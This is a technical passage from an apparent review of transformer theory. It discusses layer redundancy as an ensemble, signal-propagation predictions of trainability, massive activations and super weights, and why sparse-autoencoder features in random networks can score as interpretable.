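Late layers might also seem weak because many layers do nearly the same thing. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most layers in a language model act like an ensemble. Suppose that $\ell$ layers each contribute an estimate with the same mean and an independent error of variance $s^2$. Averaging them leaves an error of variance $s^2/\ell$. Near its minimum the loss rises with the square of the error, so the avoidable part of the loss should fall as $1/\ell$. Removing one layer from a large ensemble therefore raises the loss only slightly, even if the stream has not grown.

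They tested this on about 200 results reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, fitting

$$\text{loss} = E + a\,m^{-\alpha} + b\,\ell^{-\beta} + c\,D^{-\gamma} ,$$

where $m$ is the width, $\ell$ the number of layers and $D$ the amount of training data, and the fit determines the other letters. The depth exponent $\beta$ came out at $1.2 \pm 0.3$, consistent with 1. The average error of the fit was only 0.4 per cent, but the formula has seven adjustable numbers, and the uncertainty in the exponent is wide enough to admit other explanations.

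Liu and colleagues also measured how far each layer turns the stream in the Pythia models. The first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle. In the middle layers, the average angle was roughly proportional to $1/\ell$, so it roughly halved when the depth doubled. The random calculation gives an average proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which would fall by only 29 per cent. The updates from neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which partly matches the random description.

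Csordás and colleagues reached a related conclusion by fitting linear maps between a shallow Qwen model and a deeper one trained separately. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. Neither result rules out a contribution from growth of the residual stream, but the $1/\sqrt{l}$ law from initialisation poorly predicts how computation is distributed across trained layers.

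### Predicting trainability before training

The signal-propagation formulas described earlier predict how deep a fully connected network can be and still train. Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, extended these formulas to transformers, in which attention mixes the signals from different tokens. They assumed that all token vectors have the same squared length $q$ and that every pair has the same dot product $p$. These two numbers then describe the whole set of tokens, and one layer turns them into $q'$ and $p'$.

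For nearly parallel tokens, the angle exponent is

$$\lambda_a = \log\frac{1 - p'/q'}{1 - p/q} .$$

If the exponent $\lambda_a$ is negative, tokens grow more alike at every layer. At $\lambda_a = -0.5$, a 16-layer network preserves only about 0.03 per cent of the initial difference between them. If $\lambda_a$ is positive, nearby tokens move apart. A second exponent, $\lambda_g$, gives the rate at which gradients grow or shrink from layer to layer as they pass backwards through the network. In a plain network, both exponents change sign at the same critical point. In a transformer, they change sign at different points, and a good initialisation has to keep both near zero.

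To test this, Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers to recognise 101 kinds of food in photographs. They varied the strength of the blocks relative to the residual path and the size of the initial feedforward weights. Losses were lowest where both exponents were close to zero. A simple formula based on the larger of the two exponents' weighted deviations from zero fitted the final test loss well, up to 4.6, the loss expected from guessing.

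This is good evidence that initialisation matters, but weaker evidence that two numbers are enough in general. The experiment varied only two settings, and the two exponents are functions of those settings, so they could contain most of the relevant information even if the theory behind them were wrong. The researchers also fitted the weights in the formula to the measured losses. The networks were small image classifiers. In language models, each token can draw only on earlier ones, which breaks the assumption that all pairs of tokens are alike. Cowsik and colleagues calculated the exponents numerically for that case and found similar patterns, but did not train language models to test the prediction.

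In *Transformers Get Stable*, Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) derived formulas for the mean and variance of signals and gradients in language models, and used them to design an initialisation that allowed transformers with 1,000 layers to train. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* describes a second problem besides all tokens becoming alike. If the initial query and key weights are too large, each token attends to very few others, which makes training unstable. The paper uses its theory to draw diagrams of the settings that avoid both problems.

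A forecast like this concerns only whether training can get started, so it can be correct even if nothing in the trained network resembles the random one. If different inputs produce nearly indistinguishable activations in the top layer, the error signal contains little that training can use. Otherwise, training proceeds and soon changes the statistics the forecast was based on.

Sun and colleagues shrank the initial weights of a 130-million-parameter model to control the variance. The variance stayed small for at most a few thousand steps, but the change still lowered the final perplexity from 26.73 to 26.04. In a 250-million-parameter model, it lowered the perplexity from 21.92 to 20.98.

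### Massive activations and single critical weights

Random networks have no activations that are far larger than the rest. In a vector of 4,096 independent Gaussian numbers, the largest in magnitude is typically about 3.7 standard deviations from zero, or between five and six times the median magnitude. Even among 40 billion such numbers, the largest would be about ten times the median magnitude.

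Trained language models break this rule. Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that a handful of activations in the residual stream can be up to 100,000 times larger than typical ones. These massive activations occur in a few fixed positions of the vector and at particular tokens, often the first token in the text. Their values hardly depend on the input. Setting them to zero ruined the models, but replacing them with their average values made almost no difference, so they act like learned constants that the model depends on. They also cause attention heads to concentrate on the tokens where they occur.

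An average over units then no longer reflects the typical unit. For example, if a vector has 4,095 entries of size 1 and one entry of 1,000, its mean square is about 245, almost all of it from the large entry. Dividing the vector by its root mean square shrinks the entries of size 1 about 16-fold. An average over units can therefore no longer be treated as a sum of many small, similar contributions. Testing whether such averages concentrate across random starts would require comparing many separately trained models.

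Massive activations also complicate the evidence on growth, because a large variance could come from growth in every direction or from a few huge entries, and the two would affect later layers differently. In a stream of 768 numbers, a single entry of about 370 with the rest near zero gives a variance of 175, the value that Sun and colleagues found in their last layer. Kim and colleagues suggest that the exponential growth they measured may be related to massive activations. Pre-LN adds block outputs to the stream without limiting their size, so a huge value produced by one block persists through the layers above it. Kim and colleagues found that the variance grew within the first 6.3 billion tokens of training, but their measurements do not show when individual massive activations appeared. They say the mechanism behind these activations is still not well understood.

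Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that deleting a single weight can destroy a language model's ability to produce text, raising its perplexity about a thousandfold and reducing its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. They called such parameters super weights and found that these cause unusually large activations, which the residual stream carries to later layers.

In a random layer with 10,000 inputs, deleting one weight would change one unit's preactivation by about 1 per cent of its typical size and would not affect the layer's other units. A formula for averages over independent weights cannot describe a super weight, a single weight that the whole model depends on. A Gaussian with a learned covariance cannot either, since a fresh draw would spread the effect over many weights. Super weights make up a tiny fraction of a model, but they are some of the clearest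 evidence that the particular arrangement of weights matters.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

Random networks can also resemble trained ones in a way that misleads researchers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks an activation vector $x$ into a few parts from a large dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are learned directions and most of the coefficients $f_i(x)$ are zero. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form. To score the directions automatically, one language model describes the texts that activate a direction, and the scoring procedure checks how well that description predicts which other texts will activate it.

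In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this method to Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and to versions with random weights. The random versions earned interpretability scores similar to those of the trained ones, whether or not they kept the trained token embeddings, so those embeddings alone cannot account for the result. When the researchers replaced the information in the text with random noise, the scores fell to around chance. The high scores must therefore come from structure in the text that a random network passes on.

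This could happen because a random network gives every token its own vector, and in 4,096 dimensions two unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016. Random layers change these vectors but can keep them distinct, provided the angle exponent is not so negative that all tokens converge. A sparse autoencoder can then find a direction that is active for one word. Although the network has learned nothing about bridges, the description "the word *bridge*" predicts almost perfectly when such a direction is active.

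The automatic score measures how predictable a direction is, not how abstract it is or whether the model uses it, so the finding does not show that features in trained models are illusory. Heap and colleagues noted this limitation and found signs that directions in random models were more often tied to single tokens, while those in trained models could cover a wider range of related words. A score is hard to interpret without a random network for comparison. Tests that intervene in the model are harder for a random network to pass. For example, removing induction heads from a trained model destroys an ability to copy, which an untrained model lacks.

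### Tests on larger models

Of these measurements, those of weak late layers cover the largest models, including Llama 3.1 70B and the Qwen-2.5 family. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The number of effective layers rose with model size, but their share of the total stayed about the same. If the initial $1/\sqrt{l}$ law still held, and a layer counted as effective whenever its relative contribution exceeded a fixed threshold, the number would stay constant and the share would fall. Hu and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length used no more of their depth than the models they were built from, and that models did not use more layers on harder problems.

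Newer designs may behave differently. Many large open-weight models use mixture-of-experts layers, which activate only a few of their feedforward components for each token. In Muhtar's experiments, mixture-of-experts models with 2 and 7 billion parameters had lower variance and more effective layers than comparable ordinary models. Kim and colleagues note that Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise the outputs of their blocks, so the growth measured in pre-LN models may not occur in them.

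The evidence on trainability and on random features comes from much smaller models. Repeating the work on sparse autoencoders with an open-weight model of several hundred billion parameters would be expensive but possible, because anyone can randomise the weights. Outside researchers mostly cannot run any of these tests on closed frontier models, because the developers do not release the weights or activations.
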